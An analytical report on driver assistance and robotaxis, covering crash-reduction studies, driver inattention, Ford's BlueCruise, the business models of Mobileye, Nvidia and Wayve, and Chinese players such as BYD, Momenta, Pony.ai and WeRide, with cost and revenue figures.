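The benefit of automatic emergency braking is much clearer. In a 2017 study, Cicchino found that cars with forward-collision warnings and automatic braking ran into the back of other vehicles about half as often as the same models without them. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 56%. A partnership between NHTSA and carmakers later used a much larger dataset and found a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes overall.

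Part of this contrast arises because emergency braking is on for almost every mile, whereas owners may use Level 2 for only a small share of their driving, mostly on motorways, where crashes are already rare. If owners used it for a tenth of their miles, and it prevented a fifth of the crashes on them, total crashes would fall by at most about 2%. Studies of this kind could easily miss a reduction that small. The research does not show that Level 2 is useless for safety, but carmakers have little basis for selling it as a safety feature.

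Emergency braking, which doesn't require the car to take over the steering, should also become more capable. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour, day or night, and to start braking at speeds up to 90. The NTSB calculated that if a car going 74 miles an hour braked as early as one that could just stop from 62, it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 miles an hour. The chance of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to below 1%.

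### Attention after a month

In a study published in 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues used cameras and other instruments to record the everyday driving of 20 people in Massachusetts for a month. Ten of them had a Volvo with lane centring as well as adaptive cruise control. By the end of the month, those ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or letting go of the wheel, while using both features. Ten drivers are too few to establish how common this is, but the change resembles what Google saw in its 2012 trial.

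Several other studies that the NTSB reviewed found that drivers looked away from the road for longer, or did more things other than driving, when a Level 2 system was on. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues (2025) recorded drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel. The drivers received a warning for letting go every 3.2 miles on average.

Better driver assistance can make drivers less attentive. Reagan and colleagues found in 2025 that drivers did more things unrelated to driving with a carmaker's later system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its earlier one. Another group found that drivers stayed more engaged when the car steered less precisely and let them share the steering, an approach that a hands-free system cannot use.

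Owners also differ in what they think their cars can do. In a survey of people with Level 2 systems from three manufacturers, between 12% and 52% were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, depending on the make. So driver assistance does build trust, which is part of the case for the established carmakers. But much of that trust is in an ability the cars lack, and it does not prepare people for fully self-driving cars.

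### Can better monitoring solve this?

A carmaker could reply that these are fixable faults in how it monitors drivers. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 Level 2 systems. It rated one acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two marginal (including GM's Super Cruise) and 11 poor (including BlueCruise). The ratings covered whether a system monitored both eyes and hands, how quickly its warnings escalated, and whether it would work with the seat belt undone or emergency braking off; they did not cover how often the cars crashed.

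Europe already has stricter tests. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, a car has to warn a driver who looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two full seconds. The San Antonio driver's repeated glances would have triggered a warning under that standard. But he had already received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash and kept looking away, so another might not have saved anyone.

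Even drivers who are watching the road may fail to act. Trent Victor and colleagues reported in 2018 that 21 of 76 people on a test track hit an obstacle they were looking at because they expected the car to avoid it. Better monitoring would probably prevent some crashes like the one in San Antonio, but it cannot correct a driver's mistaken belief about what the car will do.

Mixon cites a 2025 survey in which 43% of people planning to buy a new car said hands-free motorway driving was the feature they wanted most. Ford can therefore build a good business on the convenience of BlueCruise even if the system prevents no crashes, as long as legal costs don't wipe out the profit. Ford has reason to worry about lawsuits after the Key Largo verdict against Tesla.

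### Starting again with the Fathom

In December 2026 Ford announced a second generation of BlueCruise, which will arrive with the Fathom in the autumn of 2027. It will follow a route on motorways from on-ramp to off-ramp, handling merges and interchanges while the driver supervises. Ford wants to add door-to-door driving within a few years and, according to ArcaMax, plans to launch eyes-off driving in 2028.

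Ford is building the new system largely from scratch. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that the current BlueCruise comes mostly from suppliers. Sammy Omari, who runs driver assistance at Ford, told reporters that carmakers using such systems usually have "very limited access to the actual data" and that this stops the systems from improving continuously. If that is true of BlueCruise, Ford has sold more than a million equipped vehicles without getting much of the data that was supposed to be its advantage, and the system's billion miles have been much less useful for development than they sound.

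Cars already on the road will continue to receive updates, but they lack the hardware for the new motorway features. Ford's subsidiary Latitude AI designed that hardware and its software. Ford set up Latitude with staff from Argo and is now using people from its abandoned robotaxi project to improve its driver assistance, much as GM did with Cruise.

Ford's size may help more from now on. The Fathom will start at $28,350, compared with $35,655 for GM's cheapest car with Super Cruise. Every Fathom will have the sensors and computer, whether or not the owner pays for BlueCruise, so Ford will be able to collect data from more vehicles. Omari told Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘The price is really the point’*, that the computer also doesn't need liquid cooling, which makes it easier to install in other models.

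Omari also defends going one step at a time on the grounds that Ford's average truck buyer is 55 and, he says, slower to let the vehicle drive than buyers elsewhere. But F-150 owners don't seem especially reluctant. By Ford's figures, they drove about 45% of all BlueCruise miles in 2025, partly because the F-150 is Ford's best-selling vehicle, and they doubled their use in a year.

The latest version of BlueCruise stays engaged eight times as long as the first, according to Dnistran. Fewer takeovers make the feature more pleasant to use and presumably easier to sell. But in both fatal crashes BlueCruise was still engaged, and it did not prompt the driver to take over because it had not detected the danger. Ford could therefore sell more subscriptions and reduce interruptions every year while the system still missed the hazards that a driverless car has to detect by itself.

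## Mobileye, Nvidia and Wayve: suppliers that sell to many carmakers

Most established carmakers still buy much of their driver assistance from suppliers. A supplier can spread its costs over far more cars than any one carmaker makes, but it also serves that carmaker's rivals. Ford is replacing a system it bought mostly from suppliers, partly because it wants the data.

Three suppliers matter most outside China. Mobileye sells camera systems, Nvidia sells computers and increasingly the software that runs on them, and Wayve licenses a driving system that learns from examples.

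### From one camera to a driverless van

Mobileye's main product is the EyeQ, a chip that recognises vehicles, pedestrians and lane lines in the picture from a camera behind the windscreen, so the car can brake in an emergency or stay in its lane. Mobileye (2026) says more than 250 million vehicles have been built with an EyeQ. Carmakers mostly get the chip through larger parts suppliers, according to edgar.tools, which summarises company filings. Mobileye also sells more capable systems built around the same family of chips.

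| Product | Main additions | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base driver assistance | A chip and a front camera | Drive with some help |
| Cloud-Enhanced driver assistance | A map compiled from other cars | Drive with better help |
| Surround ADAS | Sensors around the car | Let go of the wheel on motorways |
| SuperVision | More cameras and computing power | Let go of the wheel on motorways and many other roads |
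| Chauffeur | Lidar and more advanced radar | Look away under set conditions |
| Drive | Still more sensors, for fleets | Nothing, as the car has no driver |

Mobileye carries its camera software and map over from one step to the next. For eyes-off and driverless use, it adds a second system that detects the surroundings with radar and lidar. If each system missed one hazard in 10,000 and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same hazard only once in 100 million. Engineers could then close much of the reliability gap without making either system thousands of times better.

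In practice the mistakes overlap, because heavy rain impairs both cameras and lidar. A car that brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle also brakes for the false alarms of both. Still, this approach gives the staged route a plausible last step, although it requires sensors that the cars already on the road don't have.

Almost all the systems Mobileye sells are at the low end of its range. For 2025 it expected to ship 35 million to 35.5 million EyeQ chips but only about 50,000 SuperVision systems, or one for every 700 chips, according to Statementdog's *Mobileye Global Inc (MBLY) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). Mobileye received an average of $50.80 per system in the fourth quarter of 2025.

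At that price, 35 million systems bring in about $1.8 billion a year. Mobileye spent about $640 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, of which a new Israeli government grant covered $110 million. Over a full year, that rate of spending comes to roughly $35 for every car that gets a chip, whereas the carmaker in the earlier example needed $1,000 per car for a similar budget. Mobileye's spending covers products ranging from cheap cameras to robotaxis and humanoid robots.

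Driver assistance therefore pays for Mobileye's self-driving development, but with little left over. The company expects an adjusted operating profit of $380 million to $420 million for 2026, according to Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026), and the grant accounts for nearly half of that.

### A map made by customers' cars

Many cars with an EyeQ chip also help Mobileye make its map, known as REM. As the owner drives, the chip picks out lane lines, signs and kerbs and records the path the car takes. The car sends Mobileye a short description of these, about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, instead of video. Mobileye's servers combine many trips along the same road to correct errors, then send the map to cars that use it. These cars can stay in their lane where the paint has worn away, because earlier drivers' paths show where the lane runs.

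In this way, one carmaker's customers can improve another carmaker's product. The first carmaker gets a better map in return, but the map gives it no advantage over rivals that use it too.

The descriptions are cheap to send but omit most of what a Tesla video clip would show, often including why a driver slowed down. Mobileye tries to make up for this with simulation. It fills its maps with simulated drivers that learn from each other's reactions, and uses them to train the software that plans the car's movements. Mobileye says its simulators can run a billion hours of driving overnight.

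At 30 miles an hour, that would be 30 billion miles, over 100 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a driver. The two distances are hardly comparable, since artificial drivers may never do the odd things that real ones do. But if this kind of training works well, a carmaker's millions of cars are less valuable as a source of recordings, and computing power matters more.

### Volkswagen's robotaxi and its safety drivers

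After Volkswagen and Ford closed Argo AI, Volkswagen turned to Mobileye. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD is an electric van with Mobileye's Drive system, 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars. Its subsidiary MOIA is preparing a robotaxi service with the van. The project is the most direct test of whether an established carmaker can buy a driverless system from a supplier that built its business on driver assistance.

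In October 2025 Mobileye expected to start selling driverless robotaxi services in 2026 (Mobileye, 2025). More than 100 of the Volkswagens were in road tests by April, according to DoNews' *mobileye*. *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026) reports that MOIA began offering the public free rides in Hamburg in July, with safety operators on board, and planned to start in the United States later in the year with Uber and the shuttle operator Beep. At the end of October, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, still described removing the driver as "a critical milestone", so a driverless launch in 2026 looks unlikely.

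MOIA also needs money. Herger (2026) writes in *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?* that Volkswagen put shares in MOIA up for sale and that neither Uber nor its main American competitor, Lyft, wanted to join. Herger, a long-standing critic of the project, also thinks Volkswagen is about to replace Mobileye with Wayve. That is doubtful, because the headline of the *Spiegel* article he relies on names Nvidia as the supplier Volkswagen turned down, and Wayve's software is to run on hardware that Volkswagen developed with Bosch, outside the robotaxi project.

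Another customer for the van, the American robotaxi developer May Mobility, plans to put its own driving system into 10,000 ID. Buzzes by 2031 and to deliver the first by 2028, according to Stumpf's *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi*. Volkswagen might sell more robotaxis with May's system than with the one it chose.

Mobileye has decided to compete with its customers. In June 2026 it announced that it would own and run a robotaxi service in an American city from 2027, in addition to supplying carmakers (Mobileye, 2026). It plans to begin with about 100 cars and eventually have 17,000, according to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* (2026).

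Mobileye expects each robotaxi to bring in $125,000 a year, according to Statementdog's *Mobileye Global Inc (MBLY) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That is as much as it gets for about 2,500 of its average systems. A robotaxi that gave 24 rides a day, as Waymo's cars do in California, would need to bring in about $14 a ride, which is plausible. A fleet of 17,000 would bring in $2.1 billion a year, slightly more than all the revenue Mobileye expects in 2026. But Mobileye would first have to buy the cars and get them to run without a driver.

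### One driving model for many cars

Wayve, founded in 2017, uses a single learned network much like Tesla's, but it has no cars of its own. It trains a general model on recordings from more than 70 countries and many kinds of vehicle, then adapts it to each customer's car, which may have higher cameras or brakes that respond more slowly. Carmakers can also adjust the driving style to suit their brand, according to *Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform*, an announcement by Balderton, one of Wayve's investors.

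Wayve's system doesn't need a detailed map, so the company can try it in a city without surveying the streets first. On one tour, a single version drove in 90 cities in 90 days, according to the University of Cambridge. Wayve has since raised the count to more than 500 cities. This is good evidence that the model copes with unfamiliar places, which matters to a carmaker that sells the same car in many countries. But the count doesn't measure how often a person had to step in, and a driverless system has to work without that help.

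Wayve and Stellantis had a prototype running in less than two months, according to Stellantis. The first cars for customers are due in North America in 2028 and will require supervision. Most of the time in between is presumably for testing and for building the sensors and computer into a production car. Learned software has shortened prototyping much more than this later work.

Nissan will probably be the first carmaker to sell Wayve's system. It announced in April 2025 that the next version of ProPILOT, its driver assistance, would use the start-up's software from the financial year that begins in April 2027. EVMagz reports that Wayve was already integrating the software into Nissan's cars in April 2025. The software will be the central part of a system that steers, follows a route and responds to traffic while the driver watches. Nissan's earlier target date for full autonomy was 2020.

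Other carmakers have followed quickly. Mercedes-Benz signed with Wayve in September 2026, giving Wayve its third production deal for private cars in nine months (Musa, 2026, *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*). Volkswagen may be next. More than ten suppliers demonstrated their systems to Volkswagen, and Wayve won on both technology and cost, according to IT之家's *消息称Wayve将为大众供应自动驾驶解决方案* (2026). Volkswagen's own software company, Cariad, would connect Wayve's software to the rest of the car. The news came from three unnamed insiders who spoke to *Der Spiegel*, according to the German news item *Bericht* (2026).

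Wayve's robotaxis are at a much earlier stage than Waymo's. On 3 September 2026 Uber began offering rides in London in Ford Mustang Mach-Es fitted with Wayve's system. The service had fewer than 20 cars, each with a licensed operator on board (Sandle, *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*, 2026). Transport for London, which licenses taxis in the city, had approved up to 15 vehicles for a year's trial (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026). Uber (2026) says passengers pay no extra and can ask for an ordinary car instead.

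Uber and Wayve want to expand to more than ten markets. Uber will buy the cars from carmakers and operate them with Wayve's software. A carmaker therefore makes money once per robotaxi, while Uber collects fares for as long as the car runs.

### What Nvidia sells to Mercedes-Benz

Carmakers can buy almost any part of a driving system from Nvidia. Hyperion is a standard set of sensors with a computer to process their data. DRIVE AV is the driving software, and Halos is a collection of safety checks and testing tools. Nvidia also sells the data-centre computers on which other companies, including Wayve, train their software.

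Mercedes-Benz uses Nvidia's DRIVE AV for its supervised system, MB.Drive Assist Pro. The CLA saloon runs two pieces of driving software in parallel, which Nvidia calls a "dual-stack safety architecture". A learned network does most of the driving, and more conventional software keeps it within safe limits, as Waymo's separate path checker does. The CLA had the best overall result of any car in Euro NCAP's 2025 safety tests, but those tests cover crash protection and driver assistance, so they don't show that the car could drive itself.

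Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz are preparing a version of the S-Class that they call "L4-ready", meaning that it has the sensors, computing power and backup systems for driverless operation, though it may not achieve it. The work relies on Alpamayo, a family of models that reason step by step about unusual situations, such as a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Nvidia released the first of these models in January 2026 for anyone to download, along with a simulator and more than 1,700 hours of recorded driving. The model is too large for a car's computer, so developers use it to train smaller ones.

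Nvidia can afford to give this away because it makes its money from computers. Good free models would reduce what carmakers are willing to pay Wayve or Mobileye, and every carmaker that trained its own system as a result would need more of Nvidia's chips. The models would also help carmakers that want to develop their own systems, such as GM and Ford, although 1,700 hours of recordings are a small fraction of what Tesla's customers drive in a day.

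Mercedes-Benz has avoided depending on Nvidia alone. In *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, Lambert (2026) counts three separate driving systems at the company, and in China it buys from a local supplier, Momenta. Within two years, Wayve's software will run on Mercedes-Benz's hardware and inside the carmaker's operating system, MB.OS. The companies haven't named any car models or said what SAE level the system will have. Three systems cost more to test and maintain than one, but a carmaker that controls the operating system can replace a supplier without redesigning the car.

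### Anti-lock brakes or personal computers

Evans compared autonomy with anti-lock brakes, which carmakers buy from competing suppliers, and with personal computers, where Microsoft and Intel took much of the profit. Prices and contracts now give some idea which comparison fits better.

Basic driver assistance has so far become a commodity part that carmakers buy from suppliers, like brakes. Mobileye has put its chips in a quarter of a billion vehicles and still gets only about $50 for each system. Bargaining by Chinese carmakers lowered the price of its chips by about 50 cents in 2025. Mobileye warns investors that winning a place in a future model does not guarantee any revenue, and that it may have to accept less than it quoted if market conditions worsen before the carmaker places its order. Its executives also told investors in July 2026 that some carmakers try several suppliers and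 integrate the systems themselves, citing Stellantis, which buys from both Mobileye and Wayve.

Investors seem to agree. Intel bought Mobileye for about $15 billion in 2017 and still owns most of it. Mobileye wrote down its assets by $3.8 billion earlier in 2026, and in late October, soon after an all-time low, its market value was about $6 billion.

However, Mobileye's margins look more like those of a software company than a brake maker. In the second quarter of 2026, its gross margin was 66% excluding share-based pay and the accounting cost of Intel's purchase of the company, and 46% including them. A driver-assistance system that Mobileye will supply to Stellantis should earn more than twice the usual gross profit per car. When memory chips became more expensive, Mobileye passed the whole increase for SuperVision on to its customers. But SuperVision has a lower margin than the basic chips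 because it includes more hardware, so Mobileye's percentage margin falls as the price rises.

The sums become much larger once a system does more of the driving.

| | Price | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Average Mobileye system, late 2025 | $50.80, once | Mobileye |
| MB.Drive Assist Pro on the CLA | $3,950 for three years | Mercedes-Benz, which shares revenue with Nvidia |
| Robotaxi run by Mobileye (forecast) | $125,000 a year | Mobileye |

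Mercedes-Benz confirmed in 2023 that it would share revenue from automated driving with Nvidia, but did not confirm the split. If Nvidia received 30% of the $3,950, it would get $1,185 from each buyer, more than 20 times Mobileye's average. This arrangement is closer to supplying personal computers than to supplying brakes, because the supplier keeps earning money after the car leaves the factory.

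Carmakers can replace a driving-system supplier more easily than PC makers could replace Microsoft. Customers bought Windows because it ran the programs they already had, so a PC maker that dropped it would have lost those customers. A driver whose next car has a different supplier's system might need a few weeks to get used to it but would lose nothing else. Testing and approval tie a carmaker to its supplier for the life of a model, but the carmaker can choose a different supplier for the next one.

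Suppliers would have more power over carmakers if only one or two of them could make a car safe without a driver. No supplier is in that position yet. Mobileye and Wayve both still need a person on board in their public robotaxi services, and Mercedes-Benz sells Nvidia's software only at Level 2. Suppliers compete strongly in 2026, but with supervised systems, where a driver makes up for differences in quality, so this competition may not last once cars drive without one.

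### Who learns from the customers' cars

Data could also make a supplier harder to leave. As Wayve supplies more carmakers, its recordings can become more varied, and a carmaker that leaves would have to match a system trained partly on its own customers' driving. This depends on what the contracts allow. Stellantis and Wayve expect their system to improve through "real world data", but they haven't disclosed whether Wayve may use recordings from a Jeep to train the software it sells to Nissan. Ford's complaint about its suppliers suggests carmakers used to give such rights little thought.

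A carmaker can share in a supplier's gains by owning part of it. Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis invested in Wayve's latest funding round, which raised $1.2 billion and valued the company at $8.6 billion. The round's investors together got about 14% of Wayve, which the three carmakers shared with Microsoft, Nvidia, Uber and several funds. If Wayve became very profitable, the carmakers would get some of the gains, but their stakes are too small to make any of them the main beneficiary.

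### An advantage that everyone can buy

A carmaker with only a million cars on the road can buy a system from a supplier that spreads the development cost over tens of millions of cars. The carmaker doesn't need its own fleet of recording vehicles, and it avoids losses like those that made GM and Ford give up on robotaxis. If one supplier falls behind, it can try another. Buying from suppliers therefore makes it much more likely that established carmakers will still be in business when cars drive themselves.

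But the same system is available to their competitors. Qualcomm (2026), the American chipmaker, and Wayve offer carmakers a ready-made combination of chip and software that can be used even in entry-level cars. A newcomer with a factory can order it as easily as Nissan can, and doesn't have to replace older electronics first. Every car would then have supervised door-to-door driving, and competition would pass most of the benefit to buyers through lower prices.

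The staged route may still work here, since Mobileye has funded its driverless system by selling camera chips. But the supplier gains the experience. A carmaker's own history of selling driver assistance adds little if it can buy a better system after watching ten companies demonstrate theirs. The carmaker contributes the car, the brand and the dealers, or only the car if Uber or Mobileye owns the robotaxi fleet.

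Established carmakers that rely on suppliers are also behind Waymo. Waymo plans to have 20,000 driverless cars by the end of 2027, when people driving Nissans with Wayve's system will still have to watch the road. The carmakers could still catch up quickly if several suppliers developed driverless systems at about the same time, because carmakers could then bargain over the price and fit a system to millions of cars.

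## China: advanced driver assistance in cheap cars

Competition between suppliers has made driver assistance cheaper in many countries, most of all in China. In February 2025 BYD, China's largest carmaker, began fitting a system called God's Eye across its range, down to a hatchback that cost less than $10,000. If low costs and large volumes can turn driver assistance into full self-driving, that should happen first in China.

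BYD sold about 450,000 cars in 2009, so it counts as an established carmaker. Its best-known competitors in driver assistance are newcomers. Xpeng makes its own cars, while the telecoms company Huawei and the start-up Momenta supply systems to other carmakers.

### God's Eye in a $9,555 hatchback

The first 21 BYD models with God's Eye cost between about 70,000 and 200,000 yuan, according to *BYD to equip entire vehicle lineup with God's Eye advanced intelligent driving* (Monika, 2025). The cheapest, the Seagull, cost 69,800 yuan ($9,555). BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, said that such systems usually came only in cars above 200,000 yuan, Yicai Global reported in *China's BYD to Equip Its New God's Eye Self-Driving System*.

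BYD makes three versions. Computing power is in TOPS, or trillions of operations a second.

| Version | Lidars | Computing power | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three | 600 TOPS | Yangwang, BYD's luxury brand |
| B | One | 300 TOPS | Denza, Fang Cheng Bao and some flagship BYDs |
| C | None | 100 TOPS | Most BYD-brand cars, including the Seagull |

Even version C of God's Eye has 12 cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, ArenaEV reports. The system can follow a route on the motorway, change lanes and park the car, according to *Smart Driving editions of BYD Ocean Series' 11 vehicle models hit market* (Lin, 2025). The driver has to supervise it, so it is Level 2.

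In July 2025 BYD promised to pay for accidents that its automatic parking caused in China, but it made no such promise for driving on the road. BYD accepted liability where accidents cost the least, because a parking car moves at walking pace and can stop whenever the software's confidence is low.

### What happens when nobody can charge for it

BYD added God's Eye to several models without raising their prices, according to Licarco's *BYD Makes Autonomous Driving Standard Even in $10,000 Cars!* (2025). The day after the announcement, shares in Li Auto fell 6%, Xpeng 9% and Geely 10% (Lim, 2025, *BYD expands ‘God’s Eye’ intelligent driving into its entry level cars*). Investors presumably expected that these companies would have to include as standard the features that had helped them sell more expensive cars. In May BYD cut prices on 22 models, including the Seagull, which fell by a fifth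 to 55,800 yuan.

Wang predicted that driver assistance would be as essential as a seat belt or an airbag within two or three years, Just Auto reports. Carmakers have to fit seat belts and can't charge a subscription for them. A carmaker that charged separately for driver assistance in China would be competing with a hatchback that includes it. The premise that sales of driver assistance pay for its development therefore looks weak there, at least for motorway driving.

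BYD can still recover the cost through the price of the car. It sold 201,533 cars with driver assistance in August 2026, a rate of about 2.4 million a year. At that rate, the $1 billion development budget assumed earlier would come to a little over $400 a car, or about 4% of the Seagull's original price. Few companies could spread the cost over so many cars. But the money comes from BYD's profit on the whole car, which a price war reduces.

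### 230 million kilometres a day

More than 3.72 million BYDs had driver assistance by the end of August 2026, and some of them use Huawei's system instead of God's Eye, according to IT之家's *比亚迪：辅助驾驶车型保有量已超372万辆* (2026). Gasgoo's *BYD Says Over 3.33 Million Vehicles Now Equipped with Its Driver Assistance* (2026), which covered sales up to June, put the total at over 3.33 million.

BYD also says that God's Eye generates data from over 230 million kilometres of driving a day. That is about 62 km for every car in the total, which is a lot for a family car even if manual driving is counted, so the figure almost certainly includes it. The figure doesn't measure how much data the cars record or send back.

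At that rate, BYD's customers take less than nine hours to cover the 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drive in a quarter. Yet all of them still have to watch the road. If distance mattered most, BYD would be far ahead of every robotaxi company.

It may be too early to judge BYD. Tesla took ten years to get from Autopilot to a car without a driver, and BYD has offered God's Eye in cheap cars for less than two years. But a shortage of driving data is unlikely to be holding BYD back, because Waymo opened its driverless service with a few hundred cars.

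### Lidar for the price of a phone

The effect of volume on cost is clearer for lidar, because lidar makers publish their sales. RoboSense, a lidar company in Shenzhen, reported these average prices for its driver-assistance lidars in its listing prospectus and annual reports.

| Year | Average price |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 22,500 yuan |
| 2021 | 10,000 yuan |
| 2022 | 4,300 yuan |
| 2023 | 3,200 yuan |
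| 2024 | 2,600 yuan (about $360) |

Hesai, its main Chinese competitor, shipped about 441,000 lidars in the third quarter of 2025 and had revenue of 795 million yuan, or roughly 1,800 yuan per lidar. That average includes lidars for robots and other machines. Evans's 2017 forecast of a few hundred dollars per lidar has come true.

Most of the price drop came before sales volumes were large. RoboSense's price fell by four-fifths between 2020 and 2022, when it was still selling fewer than 40,000 of these lidars a year. The early units were close to prototypes, and competitors were entering the market. Over the next two years, sales grew about 14-fold, to about 520,000, and the price fell by another 40%. RoboSense sold below cost in 2022 and 2023 but made a gross profit in 2024, so higher volume seems to have cut its costs faster than its prices.

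Carmakers' orders made lidar cheap, and carmakers benefited. By the spring of 2025, a buyer in China could get a Leapmotor with lidar for less than 130,000 yuan. But the newcomers that went straight to robotaxis buy from the same suppliers, so they got the lower price too, without having to sell family cars. Hesai provides the four main lidars on Baidu's current robotaxi and four on Pony.ai's. At RoboSense's 2024 average price, four lidars would cost 10,400 yuan, less than a twentieth of the price of a Chinese robotaxi.

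### Momenta's flywheel

Momenta is unusually open about using customers' cars to develop driverless ones. It calls its strategy "one flywheel, two legs", according to a DoNews article on Momenta's prospectus. In the flywheel, recordings from cars on the road improve the software, better software wins more orders, and the additional cars send back more recordings. The first leg is Level 2 driver assistance for carmakers. The second is driverless taxis and deliveries.

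Momenta's driver-assistance business has grown fast. Its system is in more than 900,000 vehicles, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta IPO, Why Are 14 Cornerstone Investors Snapping Up Shares?* (2026). Nine of the world's ten largest carmakers have chosen it for 180 models, 张 (2026) reports in *清华学霸捧出港股IPO！奔驰丰田比亚迪都是股东，营收三年翻三倍*.

Momenta's licence fees, which carmakers pay for each car they equip, rose from 23 million yuan in 2023 to 968 million in 2025. Dividing the 2025 fees by all 900,000 equipped vehicles gives about 1,075 yuan ($150) each. The true fee per vehicle must be higher, because carmakers sold many of those vehicles in other years. Mobileye gets about $50 for its average system.

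In 2025 Momenta made a gross profit of 1.73 billion yuan and spent 1.87 billion on research and development. Gross profit from its work for carmakers therefore covered about 92% of its development spending, including on robotaxis. Momenta's case comes closer than any other to confirming that driver assistance can fund the step to driverless operation. The company that benefits is a newcomer, although Mercedes-Benz, General Motors, Toyota, SAIC and BYD own shares in it.

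Momenta's position with carmakers is less secure than it looks from the company's growth. It has a 65% share among independent suppliers of supervised city driving in China, but DoNews points out that this figure excludes Huawei, the chip company Horizon Robotics and carmakers' own systems. Five customers provided 63% of Momenta's revenue in 2025, and any of them might switch to in-house software.

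Momenta's robotaxi business is much smaller than its driver-assistance business. Momenta acknowledged in its prospectus that robotaxis contributed no significant revenue. Its partner in Shanghai, a ride-hailing company belonging to the established carmaker SAIC, got a licence for fully driverless operation in January 2026. Momenta and Uber began offering rides in Munich on 18 November 2026. The rides are free, and every car has a safety operator, according to *德国Uber平台Robotaxi首秀，Momenta联合Uber开启试运营* (隽宁 and 晓风, 2026).

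Momenta's Hong Kong listing in July 2026 was expected to raise about 5.6 billion Hong Kong dollars after costs. The company set aside a fifth of that, roughly US$145 million, for robotaxis. Waymo had raised more than 100 times that amount in February. Momenta hopes to need less money by using fewer sensors and letting ride-hailing companies run the fleets. The flywheel should also help, but Momenta did not yet have a sizeable driverless business, even with its system in 900,000 cars.

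### Xpeng and Huawei

Xpeng has followed Tesla more closely. It dropped lidar from its P7+ saloon in late 2024, relies on cameras instead, and designs its own driving chips. In November 2025 it announced three robotaxi models and said it would begin trial rides in Guangzhou in 2026.

Xpeng's robotaxi has four of these chips, with a combined 3,000 TOPS, 30 times the computing power of God's Eye C. The comparison is rough because chips differ in how efficiently they use their computing power. But if driverless operation needs close to as much as Xpeng thinks, no software update will turn a Seagull into a robotaxi. Tesla ran into this limit with its HW3 computer. The cheapest cars provide the sales volume, but their makers have to save money on the hardware that a driverless car needs.

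Huawei supplies driver assistance to established carmakers such as Chery and BAIC, and also to BYD, but sells no cars of its own design under its own name. In 2025 it said it aimed to run driverless pilots in cities from 2026. When Xpeng and Huawei announced their plans, neither was carrying the public in driverless cars, while Baidu was already giving about 260,000 driverless rides a week.

### Robotaxis at 200,000 to 300,000 yuan

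Three Chinese newcomers have taken the direct route to full self-driving on a large scale: Baidu's Apollo Go and the independent companies Pony.ai and WeRide. The vehicle costs in the table come from press reports that DoNews collected. The profit figures are per car, before research and other central costs.

| | Apollo Go | Pony.ai | WeRide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robotaxis** | Over 1,000 in 2025 | 2,768 in September 2026 | Over 2,300 in October 2026 |
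| **Cost of a car** | Just over 200,000 yuan | Under 230,000 yuan (target for 2027) | Under 300,000 yuan |
| **Profit per car** | Reported in Wuhan | Reported in Guangzhou and Shenzhen | Reported in Guangzhou |

Pony.ai and WeRide together have more robotaxis than Waymo, although their totals presumably include cars that are still in testing or have a safety operator. These cars cost 200,000 to 300,000 yuan (about $30,000 to $45,000) each, far less than the $100,000 assumed earlier for a Waymo robotaxi.

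Apollo Go gave 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025 and reached 300,000 a week at its peak, according to Shaikh (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi Rival Waymo Now Operates In 10 Cities*. By October 2026 it was in 30 cities, including some, such as London, where it was only testing. Its cars drove about 34 million km (21 million miles) in the third quarter, 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报*. That is two-fifths of Waymo's distance, but Baidu describes it as autonomous driving and does not report the driverless part separately.

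Pony.ai has cut the cost of its sensors and computers by 70% in its latest generation, according to 虎嗅's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). Its insurance premium has also fallen to about 40% of that for a taxi with a driver, from about 50% in 2025, according to the company's third-quarter results (小马智行, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). Insurers lose money if they underestimate risk, so the lower premium is useful evidence of safety from outside the company, though competition among insurers for a growing customer could also lower the price.

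Pony.ai can make money on each car and still lose money overall. Its operating loss in the third quarter was 391 million yuan, excluding share-based pay. Assuming each extra robotaxi contributed 100 yuan a day after all its own costs, Pony.ai would need about 42,500 more of them to break even, or 15 times its present fleet. This also assumes that central costs would not grow.

WeRide's figures need more caution, because its revenue in China seems too low for the number of rides it reports. Its Chinese robotaxis averaged 21 rides a day each, close to the 24 for Waymo's cars in California, according to the company's own results, 文远知行's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). But more than 90% of WeRide's robotaxi revenue of just over 100 million yuan came from abroad, leaving at most about 10 million yuan for China. At an assumed 15 yuan a ride, about 350 cars giving 21 rides a day would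 bring in that much in a quarter. WeRide had around 1,700 robotaxis outside the Middle East, most of them presumably in China.

Either many of those cars were not yet carrying paying passengers, or WeRide receives only a small part of the fares. WeRide says it makes money on each car in Guangzhou, which may be correct, but 凤凰网 notes in *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) that the company gives no amount. It spent 465 million yuan on research and development in the quarter, 1.45 times its revenue.

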